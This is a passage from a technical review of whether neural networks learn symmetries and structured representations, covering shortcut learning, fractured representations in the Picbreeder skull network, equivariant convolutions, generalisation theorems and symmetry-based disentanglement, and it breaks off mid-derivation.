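Gemini's score is the best evidence against a general claim about networks. Ollikka and colleagues do not know why it did well. It may have processed the image again in light of the two labels, as a person can, or it may have had different training data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems. Gemini's score still shows that a trained network can match people on this test.

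A network that has learned to recognize some objects in every rotation may still fail to recognize other objects when they are rotated. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) found that, in a simple setting, networks trained on every rotation of nine digits did poorly on the tenth digit in a withheld pose, unless the training rotations were closely spaced.

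### The odd quadrilateral

Geometric figures allow a cleaner test because they have no texture or familiar parts. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) showed humans and baboons six quadrilaterals at a time. Five had the same shape at different sizes and rotations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The shared shape ranged from a square to a figure with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles.

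French adults, French preschool children, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling all found the odd figure more easily when the other five were regular. Baboons that had learned the task with other pictures showed no such advantage. A convolutional network trained on photographs predicted the baboons' errors fairly well, but to predict the human errors, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues needed a model that listed properties such as parallel sides and right angles. They took this as evidence that people encode shapes in something like a symbolic language.

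Results from larger networks have since weakened the argument. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested models trained on much more data on this kind of task and found more human-like sensitivity to regularity, even though nobody had given the models a list of geometric properties. The human pattern of errors alone is therefore no longer evidence for symbols, although a similar pattern in the models doesn't prove that they encode shapes as people do.

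The baboons also show that the contrast is not simply between brains and networks. In their review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. The review also compares networks to students who memorise facts for an exam without understanding the subject. If people and animals take shortcuts too, then taking one does not show that a learner is incapable of anything better.

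### Two networks that draw the same skull

Tests like these compare outputs, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can agree on every output and still differ in whether they capture the output's structure. The paper's fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary gradient training tends to split a single concept across disconnected parts of a network (fracture) and to mix things that ought to be independent (entanglement). In the ideal alternative, a unified factored representation, the network computes each regularity once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent factors separate.

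The function |x|, whose graph is a V, gives a small example of fracture. One network could compute it as k·(max(0, x) + max(0, −x)) with k = 1, and another as a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x) with a = b = 1. Their outputs are the same for every x, but the first network stores the slope once, as k, and the second stores it twice, as a and b. Reducing k to 0.5 therefore flattens both arms of the V equally, while reducing a to 0.5 flattens only the right arm.

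Kumar and colleagues found a larger example in Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated or combined the networks that drew them, occasionally adding units and connections. Most visitors had no fixed target. One line of pictures became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face, and eventually produced a picture of a skull.

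Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Each unit produces one number per pixel, so its activity can be displayed as a picture too. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and particular units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the final layer.

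Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull, usually breaking its symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and released the full set. The trained network's disorder also appeared when they used only ReLU units.

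A network can store a meaningful factor in a combination of units, so changing single weights might miss it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after rotating a layer's coordinates. The evolved network still produced recognisable variations on a skull, while the trained one still produced distortions. This makes it unlikely that a simple rotation would reveal hidden order in the trained network, but a nonlinear change of coordinates still might.

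The test favours the evolved network. Picbreeder alters networks at random and lets people keep the results they like, so it selects for networks whose small changes look meaningful. The network trained by gradient descent only had to match the pixels. The comparison shows that a much more orderly network exists for the same picture and that ordinary training did not find it, but it doesn't show how often such networks exist for other tasks.

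### Whether gradient descent can find the orderly network

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of learning, because the evolved network had symmetry before it had a face. They do not claim that gradient descent must produce fracture. The same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it searched for a fixed target picture without people choosing along the way, so having a fixed target may matter more than the search method.

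The wiring matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse connections, retrained its other weights by gradient descent and got partly symmetrical units. In dense networks, they repeatedly removed units whose activity nearly duplicated another unit's. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. To score the results, they altered each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the object. Removing duplicates gave scores above zero, while three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. However, a weight also passes this test if changing it has no visible effect, so a high score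 can reflect robustness as well as meaningful parts.

Changing the loss can have a similar effect. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network to compress the main network's internal activity, and penalised the main network when its activity was hard to compress. Networks trained this way drew a butterfly using more symmetrical units than ordinarily trained networks did, though not from every random starting point. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the skull paper.

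They also tested generalisation, which the pictures can't show. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97 and recorded when it reached 99% accuracy on the other half. With weight decay alone the median was 98,000 steps, and the best version of the new penalty reduced it to 8,000. This count leaves out training the second network. Part of the gain came from compression itself, because some versions sped up learning by a factor of two to three even when the second network stayed frozen at random weights. All eight runs with weight decay alone eventually reached 99%, so ordinary training also found a general solution to this problem, but much later.

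Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the original paper, tested whether orderly representations make a practical difference when networks are trained further, in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each network on one region of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards a slightly changed version and then back to the original, 30 times. They then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. For four such changes, the evolved networks showed less damage than the trained ones. When the change was a large X painted on one side of the skull, which does not fit the evolved network's organisation, both kinds deteriorated badly.

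Those four changes came from altering the evolved networks' own weights, which could have given those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network again forgot less, although some other edits worked less well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more.

This experiment is better evidence about entanglement than about fracture. If the network with separate weights a and b trains only on positive values of x, b receives no gradient, so the left arm of the V does not change. The network forgets nothing even though it is fractured. Forgetting requires parts of the network that serve both old and new inputs in conflicting ways.

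### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull image to everything a large model can do, with each pixel standing for one question and its colour for the answer. The analogy leaves out new questions, because a skull network trains on all 65,536 pixels of its picture and never has to generalise to a second skull. The skull experiment therefore cannot show that fracture causes errors on shifted data. A language model trains on many related examples, which may make one shared mechanism easier to learn than hundreds of separate ones. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and propose testing it by training networks on increasing numbers of skulls.

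Their direct evidence from large models is weaker. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3 always added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, and always got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that broader training can hide a fracture without repairing it, just as the trained network's skull looks perfect despite the fracture inside the network. That may be so, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis even though errors count for it, so testing it requires evidence from inside the model.

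Such evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates, and that a network trained on the board game Othello relies on many narrow rules about particular squares. Sheppard and colleagues cite work that found orderly, low-dimensional patterns for counting, colours and days of the week in language models. They suggest that models form unified representations of subjects when training data are plentiful and fractured ones when data are scarce. This would also explain why errors disappear from familiar tasks first. Researchers could test it by comparing a model's internal patterns on common and rare subjects.

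### Rules from a few examples

A more direct challenge to the claim that networks can't infer rules came in 2023, when Lake, who had led the 2017 paper, and Baroni published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave people a few instructions in an invented language, where some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. To carry out new combinations, people had to work out each word's role as well as its meaning. They were right about four times in five.

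Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks of this kind. The meanings of the words changed from one task to the next, so the network could not keep lowering its loss by memorising associations between words and outputs, and had to use the examples given in each task. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns across tasks how to learn a new one. It did about as well as people and made similar mistakes, such as assuming that each word always stands for exactly one circle. It failed on outputs longer than those it had practised and on unfamiliar sentence structures. Even so, changing the training tasks without changing the architecture produced behaviour that Lake's earlier work had presented as a human strength.

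Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure the same ability on a wider range of rules. Each of its original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Low scores used to be a standard argument that networks only match patterns, but that argument no longer holds in its simple form because scores rose steeply in 2025 and 2026.

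ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has evaluated models through more than one harness, the software that presents the puzzles and manages what the model can keep in memory between steps. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a fair comparison between models has to use the same harness. Chollet's definition also accounts for practice, so a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles gives weaker evidence of efficient learning than a person who solves one at first sight, even if both get the right answer.

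## The case for building symmetry into the network

The parts and causes that Lake and colleagues wanted networks to learn are hard to express as a condition on a network's weights, but symmetry is easier. A designer who knows that shifting an input should not change its label can write this as an equation and allow only weights that satisfy it. Gradient descent then searches only functions with that symmetry, whatever the training data.

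### Four pixels and a shift

Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, x₁ to x₄, and a layer computes four outputs, each a weighted sum of all four pixels. The layer has 16 weights. A cyclic shift moves every pixel one place to the right and brings the last pixel round to the front. An equivariant layer must commute with this shift, meaning that shifting the pixels and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting the outputs.

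The shift moves pixel j to place j + 1 and output i to place i + 1. The weight from pixel j to output i must therefore equal the weight from pixel j + 1 to output i + 1, counting round from 4 to 1. This condition leaves only four different weights, a, b, c and d:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | a | d | c | b |
| Output 2 | b | a | d | c |
| Output 3 | c | b | a | d |
| Output 4 | d | c | b | a |

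Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying by a circulant matrix is a convolution, because every output applies the same weights to the pixels around its position. With a = 1, b = −1 and the other two weights zero, each output is a pixel minus the one to its left, so the layer detects edges. It turns (0, 1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1). The shifted picture (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (−1, 0, 1, 0), which is the first output shifted by one place.

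A readout that computes a single number w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ is invariant only if all four weights are equal. An invariant readout therefore has one free weight and can compute only multiples of the sum of the pixels.

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) gives a formula for such counts. For each transformation in the group, the formula multiplies the trace of the matrix that transforms the input by the trace of the matrix that transforms the output, then averages these products over the group. When a transformation only rearranges pixels, its trace is the number of pixels that stay in place. The shift by zero places therefore has a trace of 4, and the other three shifts, which move every pixel, have a trace of 0. For the layer, the formula gives (4 × 4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4 weights. The readout's output stays the same under every shift,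 so its output trace is always 1, and the formula gives (4 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 weight.

Building shift symmetry into a linear map reduces the number of independent weights, and the reduction grows with the size of the picture. A linear map from a picture of 28 × 28 pixels to another of the same size has 614,656 weights. Requiring it to commute with every wrap-around shift leaves 784 independent weights. Ordinary convolutional networks reduce the number further by setting all but a small patch of those 784 weights to zero.

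A network also needs nonlinear steps. Applying ReLU to each output separately commutes with shifts, as does adding the same constant at every position. A stack of equivariant layers is equivariant, so the designer can check each layer on its own. Summing or averaging over positions at the end makes the whole network invariant.

### Rotations, averaging and standard poses

Convolution commutes with shifts because it applies one filter at every position. Cohen and Welling get equivariance to a larger group by applying the filter in every position and orientation that the group contains. For a picture f and a filter ψ, their group convolution has one output for each transformation g:

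[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

The sum runs over pixel positions y, and ψ(g⁻¹y) is the filter after g has moved it. If another transformation u moves the picture first, f(y) becomes f(u⁻¹y). Replacing y with uy in the sum then gives [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g), which is the original outputs rearranged. The proof uses only the rules for composing and undoing transformations, so it works for any group of transformations of the pixel grid.

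For the group p4, which combines shifts with quarter turns, the first layer produces four maps from each filter, one per orientation. Suppose the filter responds to a bright area above a dark one. Rotating the picture a quarter turn clockwise moves the responses from the "bright above" map to the "bright to the right" map and rotates them by the same amount. The next layer has to combine orientations as well as positions, so a 3 × 3 filter there has 36 weights for each incoming feature, compared with 144 in an ordinary layer connecting four maps to four maps.

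In 2016 this design achieved the best results then known on two image benchmarks. Cohen and Welling reported an error of 2.28% on rotated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error was 6.46%, or 4.19% with data augmentation. In both benchmarks, the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures.

A designer usually has to approximate a continuous group with a finite one. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses a network built for eight rotations, which is exactly equivariant to multiples of 45 degrees and only approximately equivariant to the angles in between.

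Two other methods leave the inside of the network alone. One averages the network's output over all transformed versions of the input, so that an unconstrained model f becomes

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx)

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Transforming x only changes the order of the terms, so f̄ is invariant. For an equivariant output, each term has to undo its own transformation before the average. The method is exact for a finite group, but it runs the network once per transformation.

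Canonicalisation takes less computation. It transforms each input into a standard pose, applies an ordinary network, and then reverses the transformation on the output. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives the formula φ(x) = c(x)·f(c(x)⁻¹x), where f is the network and c(x) is the transformation that takes the standard pose to x. On four pixels, c could return how many places a run of bright pixels has shifted from the left edge. For (0, 0, 1, 1) it returns 2, and f receives (1, 1, 0, 0).

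This c fails on symmetric inputs. Shifting (1, 0, 1, 0) by two places leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant c would have to return two different answers for the same input. The usual remedy is to let c return either answer. This doesn't affect a classifier, because both answers lead to the same standard pose.

Researchers can also train c together with the main network. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) passes every transformed version of the picture through a small network and picks the pose whose output best matches a reference vector. The small network doesn't need to be equivariant because it is applied to every pose.

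*Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) reports that a learned canonicaliser made an image classifier's accuracy almost independent of rotation, but lowered it by nearly four points on upright pictures. A pretrained classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 pictures tilted by at most 10 degrees scored 97.0% on upright test pictures and 57.8% on rotated ones. With a learned canonicaliser, the scores were 93.3% and 93.0%. Training on arbitrary rotations instead gave 94.9% and 90.1%.

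### A shortcut that the constraint removes

Suppose the training data contain one picture of class A, (1, 0, 0, 0), and one of class B, (0, 0, 1, 1). The number of bright pixels determines the class, and either pattern can appear at any position in later data. Position is a spurious feature because A happens to be bright on the left in training and B on the right.

The readout (−1, 0, 1, 0) subtracts the first pixel from the third. It gives A a score of −1 and B a score of +1, so its sign fits both training pictures. The table shows the results for the shifted versions.

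| Picture | True class | Third pixel minus first | Sum of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), in training | A | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | A | +1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), in training | B | +1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | B | −1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | B | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | B | +1 | 2 |

The position readout misclassifies the shifted A at (0, 0, 1, 0) as a B, misclassifies two shifted Bs, and gives no answer for two other pictures. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, would find a slightly different readout, (−1, 0, ½, ½), but it would also misclassify (0, 0, 1, 0) as a B. The invariant readout can only use the sum, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies all eight pictures correctly.

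The constraint works here without any shifted examples. Because f(gx) = f(x), an invariant classifier that labels one picture correctly also labels every transformed version in its orbit correctly, however rarely those versions occur in the training data.

A single invariant readout discards too much information for most tasks. The pictures (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have the same sum, although no shift turns one into the other. An equivariant layer before the sum can separate them. For example, a layer with outputs ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ − 1) gives 1 where a bright pixel has a bright neighbour to its left and 0 elsewhere, so its outputs sum to 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second.

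Now suppose the pixels have colour, and every A in the training data is red and every B green, with colour again spurious. A shift-invariant readout can use two totals, the red brightness R and the green brightness G. The rule 2R + 2G − 3 counts bright pixels regardless of colour and gives −1 for the red A and +1 for the green B. The rule −⅔R + ⅔G − ⅓ gives the same two scores but mostly compares the colours. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, learns the second rule, which gives a green A a score of +⅓ and so misclassifies it as a B.

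Both rules are invariant, because shifting a picture doesn't change its colour, just as rotating a photograph of a cow doesn't remove the grass. Gradient training therefore has the same bias among invariant functions as it had among all functions. A designer who already suspects that colour is a spurious cue could add the swap of red and green to the symmetry group, which would force the two weights to be equal. But the network could then not use colour even when it is relevant, such as when separating ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

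### What invariance gains on symmetric data

Before 2021, theorists had mostly proved upper bounds on the error of invariant models. A smaller upper bound does not prove that building in invariance helps, because gradient descent might choose an almost invariant function without it. Elesedy and Zaidi then proved that building in invariance has a strictly positive benefit.

They split any predictor f into its average over the group, f̄, and the remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over every orbit. Suppose the true function is invariant, the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs, and the distribution of inputs is invariant, so that an input and its transformed versions are equally likely. Then

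error(f) − error(f̄) = average of f⊥(x)²

where error means the expected squared error on new data. Any predictor that isn't invariant does worse than its own average, by exactly the size of its non-invariant part.

We can check this on the eight pictures in the table, treating them as equally likely and labeling A as −1 and B as +1. The position readout has a mean squared error of 1.75. Its weights sum to zero, so averaging it over the shifts gives a predictor that always outputs 0, with an error of 1. The difference, 0.75, is also the mean of the squared scores in the third column. Averaging after training therefore lowers the error but leaves a classifier that cannot tell A from B. Training an invariant model with a constant term from the start would give 2 × sum − 3, which has zero error.

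For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the expected gap between the ordinary least-squares solution and its average. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, there are n training examples with noise variance σ², and D is the number of weight directions that the symmetry rules out. When n > d + 1,

expected gap = σ² D / (n − d − 1)

For four pixels under cyclic shifts, d = 4 and D = 3. With label noise variance σ² = 1, the gap is 0.6 for 10 examples and 0.03 for 100. Reflecting one coordinate rules out one direction, while allowing every permutation of d coordinates rules out d − 1. So a symmetry helps more when it rules out more directions, when the labels are noisier, and when there are fewer examples. With fewer examples than inputs, the gap remains positive even without noise, because the examples do not determine the weights.

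The proof requires the data distribution to be invariant. If only the two training pictures ever occurred, the position readout would have no error and its average would have an error of 1, so enforcing invariance by averaging would make predictions worse. Many real datasets violate this assumption to some degree.

The same assumption limits how the theorem applies to spurious features. If every shifted A is as common as the original and has the same label, position does not predict the class. The gain that Elesedy and Zaidi measure comes from not fitting noise with directions that carry no information about the label. This improves ordinary accuracy when data is limited, but in the four-pixel example, position predicted the class in training and then stopped predicting it. The relevant guarantee in that case is f(gx) = f(x), which holds under any distribution but doesn't ensure that the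 classifier labels x correctly.

Building in symmetry can help even when the data distribution is not invariant. Photographs have a usual way up, but *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) reports that building rotations and reflections into a standard network improved its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One successful design used eight rotations in the early layers, four in the middle and none at the end. A plausible reason is that edges and textures occur at every angle even when whole scenes do not.

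### Whether ordinary networks can learn the symmetry instead

Building in a symmetry would matter less if an unconstrained model could learn it from the data. The model would have to learn it from partial evidence, with some objects shown in every orientation and others in only one, just as a child turns toys over in every direction but sees a wardrobe only upright. Perin and Deny tested whether a model can do this in their experiment with a withheld digit pose.

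Perin and Deny took the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and made N copies of each image, rotated in equal steps around the full circle. They removed only the upright pose of one digit, such as 5, and trained the networks on 90% of the remaining images. Then they measured accuracy on the other 10% and, separately, on the upright 5s. They repeated this with each digit in turn.

The experiment covered three kinds of network: a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP); a convolutional network (CNN); and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the picture into patches and learns how to combine them. With eight rotations, all three did about as well on the random 10% as on the training data, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of rotations,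 and the networks succeeded once the steps between rotations were small enough.

The explanation approximates the trained network by kernel regression, as is standard. Their predictions converge as the network's width goes to infinity. A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs, and kernel regression predicts a new input's label as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with weights chosen to fit the training labels exactly. The network's architecture determines the kernel, and training does not change it.

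Perin and Deny take two orbits of N pictures each, one labelled +1 and the other −1, and arrange the 2N pictures in a ring with the labels alternating. Let K be the table of all pairwise similarities. If similarity depends only on the distance between two places in the ring, K is circulant, like the four-pixel layer, and its eigenvectors are waves around the ring. Each wave has an eigenvalue λ, which is large when the kernel fits that pattern easily. The alternating labels are the highest-frequency wave, with eigenvalue λ_N.

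Leaving out example i and predicting it from the rest gives an error of [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels. Since y is an eigenvector, K⁻¹y = y/λ_N. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues, ⟨λ⁻¹⟩. The size of the error is therefore

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

With labels of ±1, the prediction has the right sign whenever ε is below 1.

Two pictures per class, arranged in a ring, are enough to show this. Each picture has similarity p to its two neighbours, which belong to the other class, and similarity q to its own rotated version across the ring, which belongs to the same class. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2p + q, 1 − q (twice) and λ_N = 1 − 2p + q. If a picture resembles its neighbours more than its rotated version, say with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, then λ_N is 0.2 and ε is about 2.5, so the prediction has the wrong sign. If it resembles its rotated version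 more, say with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, then λ_N is 1.4 and ε is about 0.46, so the prediction is correct.

The formula favours success when the classes are far apart in the similarity space that the architecture defines, which makes λ_N large, and when the pictures within each orbit lie close together. A smooth kernel gives very small eigenvalues to many of the intermediate waves on a dense orbit, so the average of their inverses becomes large and the error falls. In both cases the network classifies the missing pose correctly because similar pictures of the same class surround it, not because the network has learned from the complete orbits of the other digits that rotation preserves identity.

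The rule that rotating a digit doesn't change it is simple for a person, but simplicity bias in trained networks is closer to a bias towards smoothness, where nearby inputs get similar outputs. An upside-down 4 may be nearer in pixels to a 6 than to an upright 4, so smoothness alone wouldn't lead a network to group the two 4s.

Real digits do not form a perfectly regular ring, so Perin and Deny made the similarity table circulant by averaging along its diagonals, a step they say they cannot justify in advance. They compared the error predicted by their formula with the error of exact kernel regression on many pairs of digits, and the two agreed well for MLPs and for CNNs that end in a fully connected layer. The formula also roughly matched ordinary finite-width MLPs. With ten classes and 13 examples of each digit, it reproduced the gradual rise in accuracy as the rotations became denser.

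When the architecture has the right symmetry, the same formula gives perfect generalisation. A CNN that ends by averaging over all positions assigns the same similarity to every pair of pictures in a shift orbit. Some eigenvalues are then zero, so the average inverse is infinite and ε is 0. In the experiments, such a network classified the missing shifted digit with only rounding error. A CNN with a fully connected last layer did not generalise well on the same task, although its convolutions were equivariant. Its last layer has separate weights for each position, so it can learn a position rule like (−1, 0, 1, 0).

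The CNN with averaging at the end also made remarkably small errors on missing rotations, even though it has no built-in rotational symmetry, and the formula was least accurate for this network. Perin and Deny suggest that rotated versions of a digit share local structure that the averaging preserves, but they have no full explanation. A constraint for one symmetry may therefore help with another.

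The largest uncertainty is the infinite-width assumption. A real network's kernel changes during training, often quickly at first, and those changes are how it learns features. Perin and Deny accept that networks whose kernels change might, in some cases, learn a symmetry and extend it to new classes. Their finite networks did not, but these were trained from scratch on small images of digits. The result is good evidence about ordinary supervised training on such data, but weaker evidence about large models with varied training.

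Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, prove limits that do not require a fixed kernel. They study the symmetry of the training procedure, not of the trained network. If the first layer is fully connected and its weights start as independent random draws from one distribution, scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way makes no difference to how well the network learns, because it starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. The network can therefore learn a function efficiently only if it can learn every scrambled version of that function equally efficiently.

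For some functions, such as the product of half of a long list of ±1 inputs, the scrambled versions have so little in common that noisy gradient descent cannot make useful progress on any of them with a reasonable number of steps and reasonable precision. Adding layers does not change which functions of such inputs fully connected networks can begin to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà also cite a task in which a convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples while a fully connected one needs a number that grows with the square of the input size. These theorems show that an architecture without built-in structure can be far less efficient in ways that longer training or more depth cannot fix. Because they concern efficiency on worst-case functions, they do not show that a network must fail on a withheld rotation.

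A different training objective can make a network learn a symmetry that its designer did not build in. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that if a network of a certain form is invariant to a finite group, its weights must match that group's waves, up to a linear transformation. For cyclic shifts of four pixels, one of these waves is (1, −1, 1, −1). Shifting a picture can change only the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, so the absolute value is invariant. This value is 0 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 2 for (1, 0, 1, 0), so it distinguishes the two pictures.

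With enough of these waves, one can work out how the group's transformations combine. Marchetti and colleagues did this with a network trained on an objective that rewarded invariance. The theorem also holds if the network is only approximately invariant, within certain bounds. But it describes the weights of a network that is already invariant, and does not imply that training on class labels alone will make a network invariant.

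### The same test for moral judgements

Transforming the input of an equivariant layer gives the same result as transforming its output. One speculative proposal applies this condition to the moral judgements of AI systems. If a language model advises reporting someone for embezzlement, replacing that person's name with another should change only the name in the advice.

Philip Kreer and Nicky Case objected that language models operate on the form of sentences while moral claims concern meaning, so a consistency test on wording may miss what matters. *Alignment from equivariance II* suggests using translation to address this objection. A researcher asks a model in English whether to do some action, has the same model translate the question into German, and asks it again. The model passes on that question if its "yes" or "no" agrees with its "ja" or "nein". The hope is that this test can identify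 what a model means apart from the words it uses.

This test checks the model's outputs but doesn't show how to build the property into its weights. Pixel shifts form a group in which each element has a simple matrix, and the circulant layer follows from those matrices. Translation between languages has no such matrix, and translating a sentence into another language and back often changes it. A failed test could therefore result from a poor translation as easily as from an inconsistent judgement.

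Passing would not show that the judgements are right, since a model that answers "yes" to every question in both languages also passes. The test would also miss a prejudice that affects the English and German answers equally, just as requiring the same output under shifts does not rule out reliance on colour.

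## The case that symmetry separates factors of variation

A shift-invariant network can still use colour as a shortcut, so some researchers want to use symmetry to organise a network's internal code as well as stabilise its output. If position, colour and every other factor each had its own part of the code, a later classifier could use one part and ignore the rest. Equivariance alone isn't enough to produce such a code, and newer methods try to supply what is missing.

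### Defining factors by what changes them

In 2018 researchers still disagreed about what a disentangled code was, including whether several numbers could represent one factor. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining each factor by the transformation that changes it. For example, horizontal position is what changes when an object moves sideways, and colour is what changes when someone repaints it.

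Their definition starts from a group G of transformations of the world that splits into a direct product, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. Every transformation in G is then a unique combination of one transformation from each Gᵢ, and the order of the combination makes no difference. Let f(w) be the code that an encoder network computes from a picture of the world in state w. The code is disentangled with respect to this splitting if it meets three conditions:

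1. The group G acts on the codes as well as on the world.
2. The encoder is equivariant: f(gw) = g f(w).
3. The code splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and only transformations in Gᵢ change Zᵢ.

If every transformation acts on the code as multiplication by a matrix, the code is linearly disentangled.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with one object on a grid. It can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid, and its hue can move in steps around a colour wheel. If each factor has N values, there are N³ states, and a linearly disentangled code is

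f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

Each of these complex numbers is a point on a circle in its own plane, so the code consists of six real numbers. A step to the right moves the first point 1/N of the way around its circle and leaves the other two unchanged.

With N = 4, each step is a quarter turn. Columns 0 to 3 have the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a step right from column 3 leads back to (1, 0). An object in column 1 and row 0 with hue 2 has the code (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0). Moving it one step right changes only the first pair, from (0, 1) to (−1, 0).

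The plain coordinates (x, y, c) would also be disentangled and need only three numbers, but no matrix can add one to columns 0, 1 and 2 while taking column 3 back to 0. A network that Higgins and colleagues trained on pictures of such a grid learned roughly these coordinates and lost the wrap-around. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved that a linearly disentangled code for just the two cyclic positions needs at least four numbers.

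The definition takes the splitting of the group as given, but the same group can split in several ways. With only column x and hue c, "step right" and "change hue" generate all the transformations, but so do "step right" and "step right while changing hue". The code (x − c, c) is disentangled with respect to the second pair, because a plain step right changes only x − c and the combined step changes only c. Yet x − c depends on both position and hue. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may split in ways that mix position and colour. They call such splittings unnatural and leave finding the natural one to later work, suggesting that an agent could discover it by acting on the world.

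Some factors cannot be split into smaller ones. Rotations of an object about three perpendicular axes look like three factors, but the result depends on their order. Suppose an arrow points along (0, 0, 1). A quarter turn about the x-axis moves it to (0, −1, 0), and a quarter turn about the z-axis then moves it to (1, 0, 0). In the opposite order, the z-turn does nothing and the x-turn leaves the arrow at (0, −1, 0). If each turn changed only its own part of the code, both orders would give the same code for two different poses. All three-dimensional rotations therefore have to share one part of the code, although that part can still be separate from the part for colour.

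### Still pictures leave the factors undetermined

Many attempts to learn disentangled codes used only unlabelled pictures. They usually relied on a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses a picture into a short code, another reconstructs the picture from that code, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a simple distribution. Researchers added more penalties to make the numbers in the code statistically independent, hoping they would then match the independent factors behind the pictures.

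Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. Suppose that size z₁ and hue z₂ determine each picture, and that they vary independently with a standard normal distribution. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

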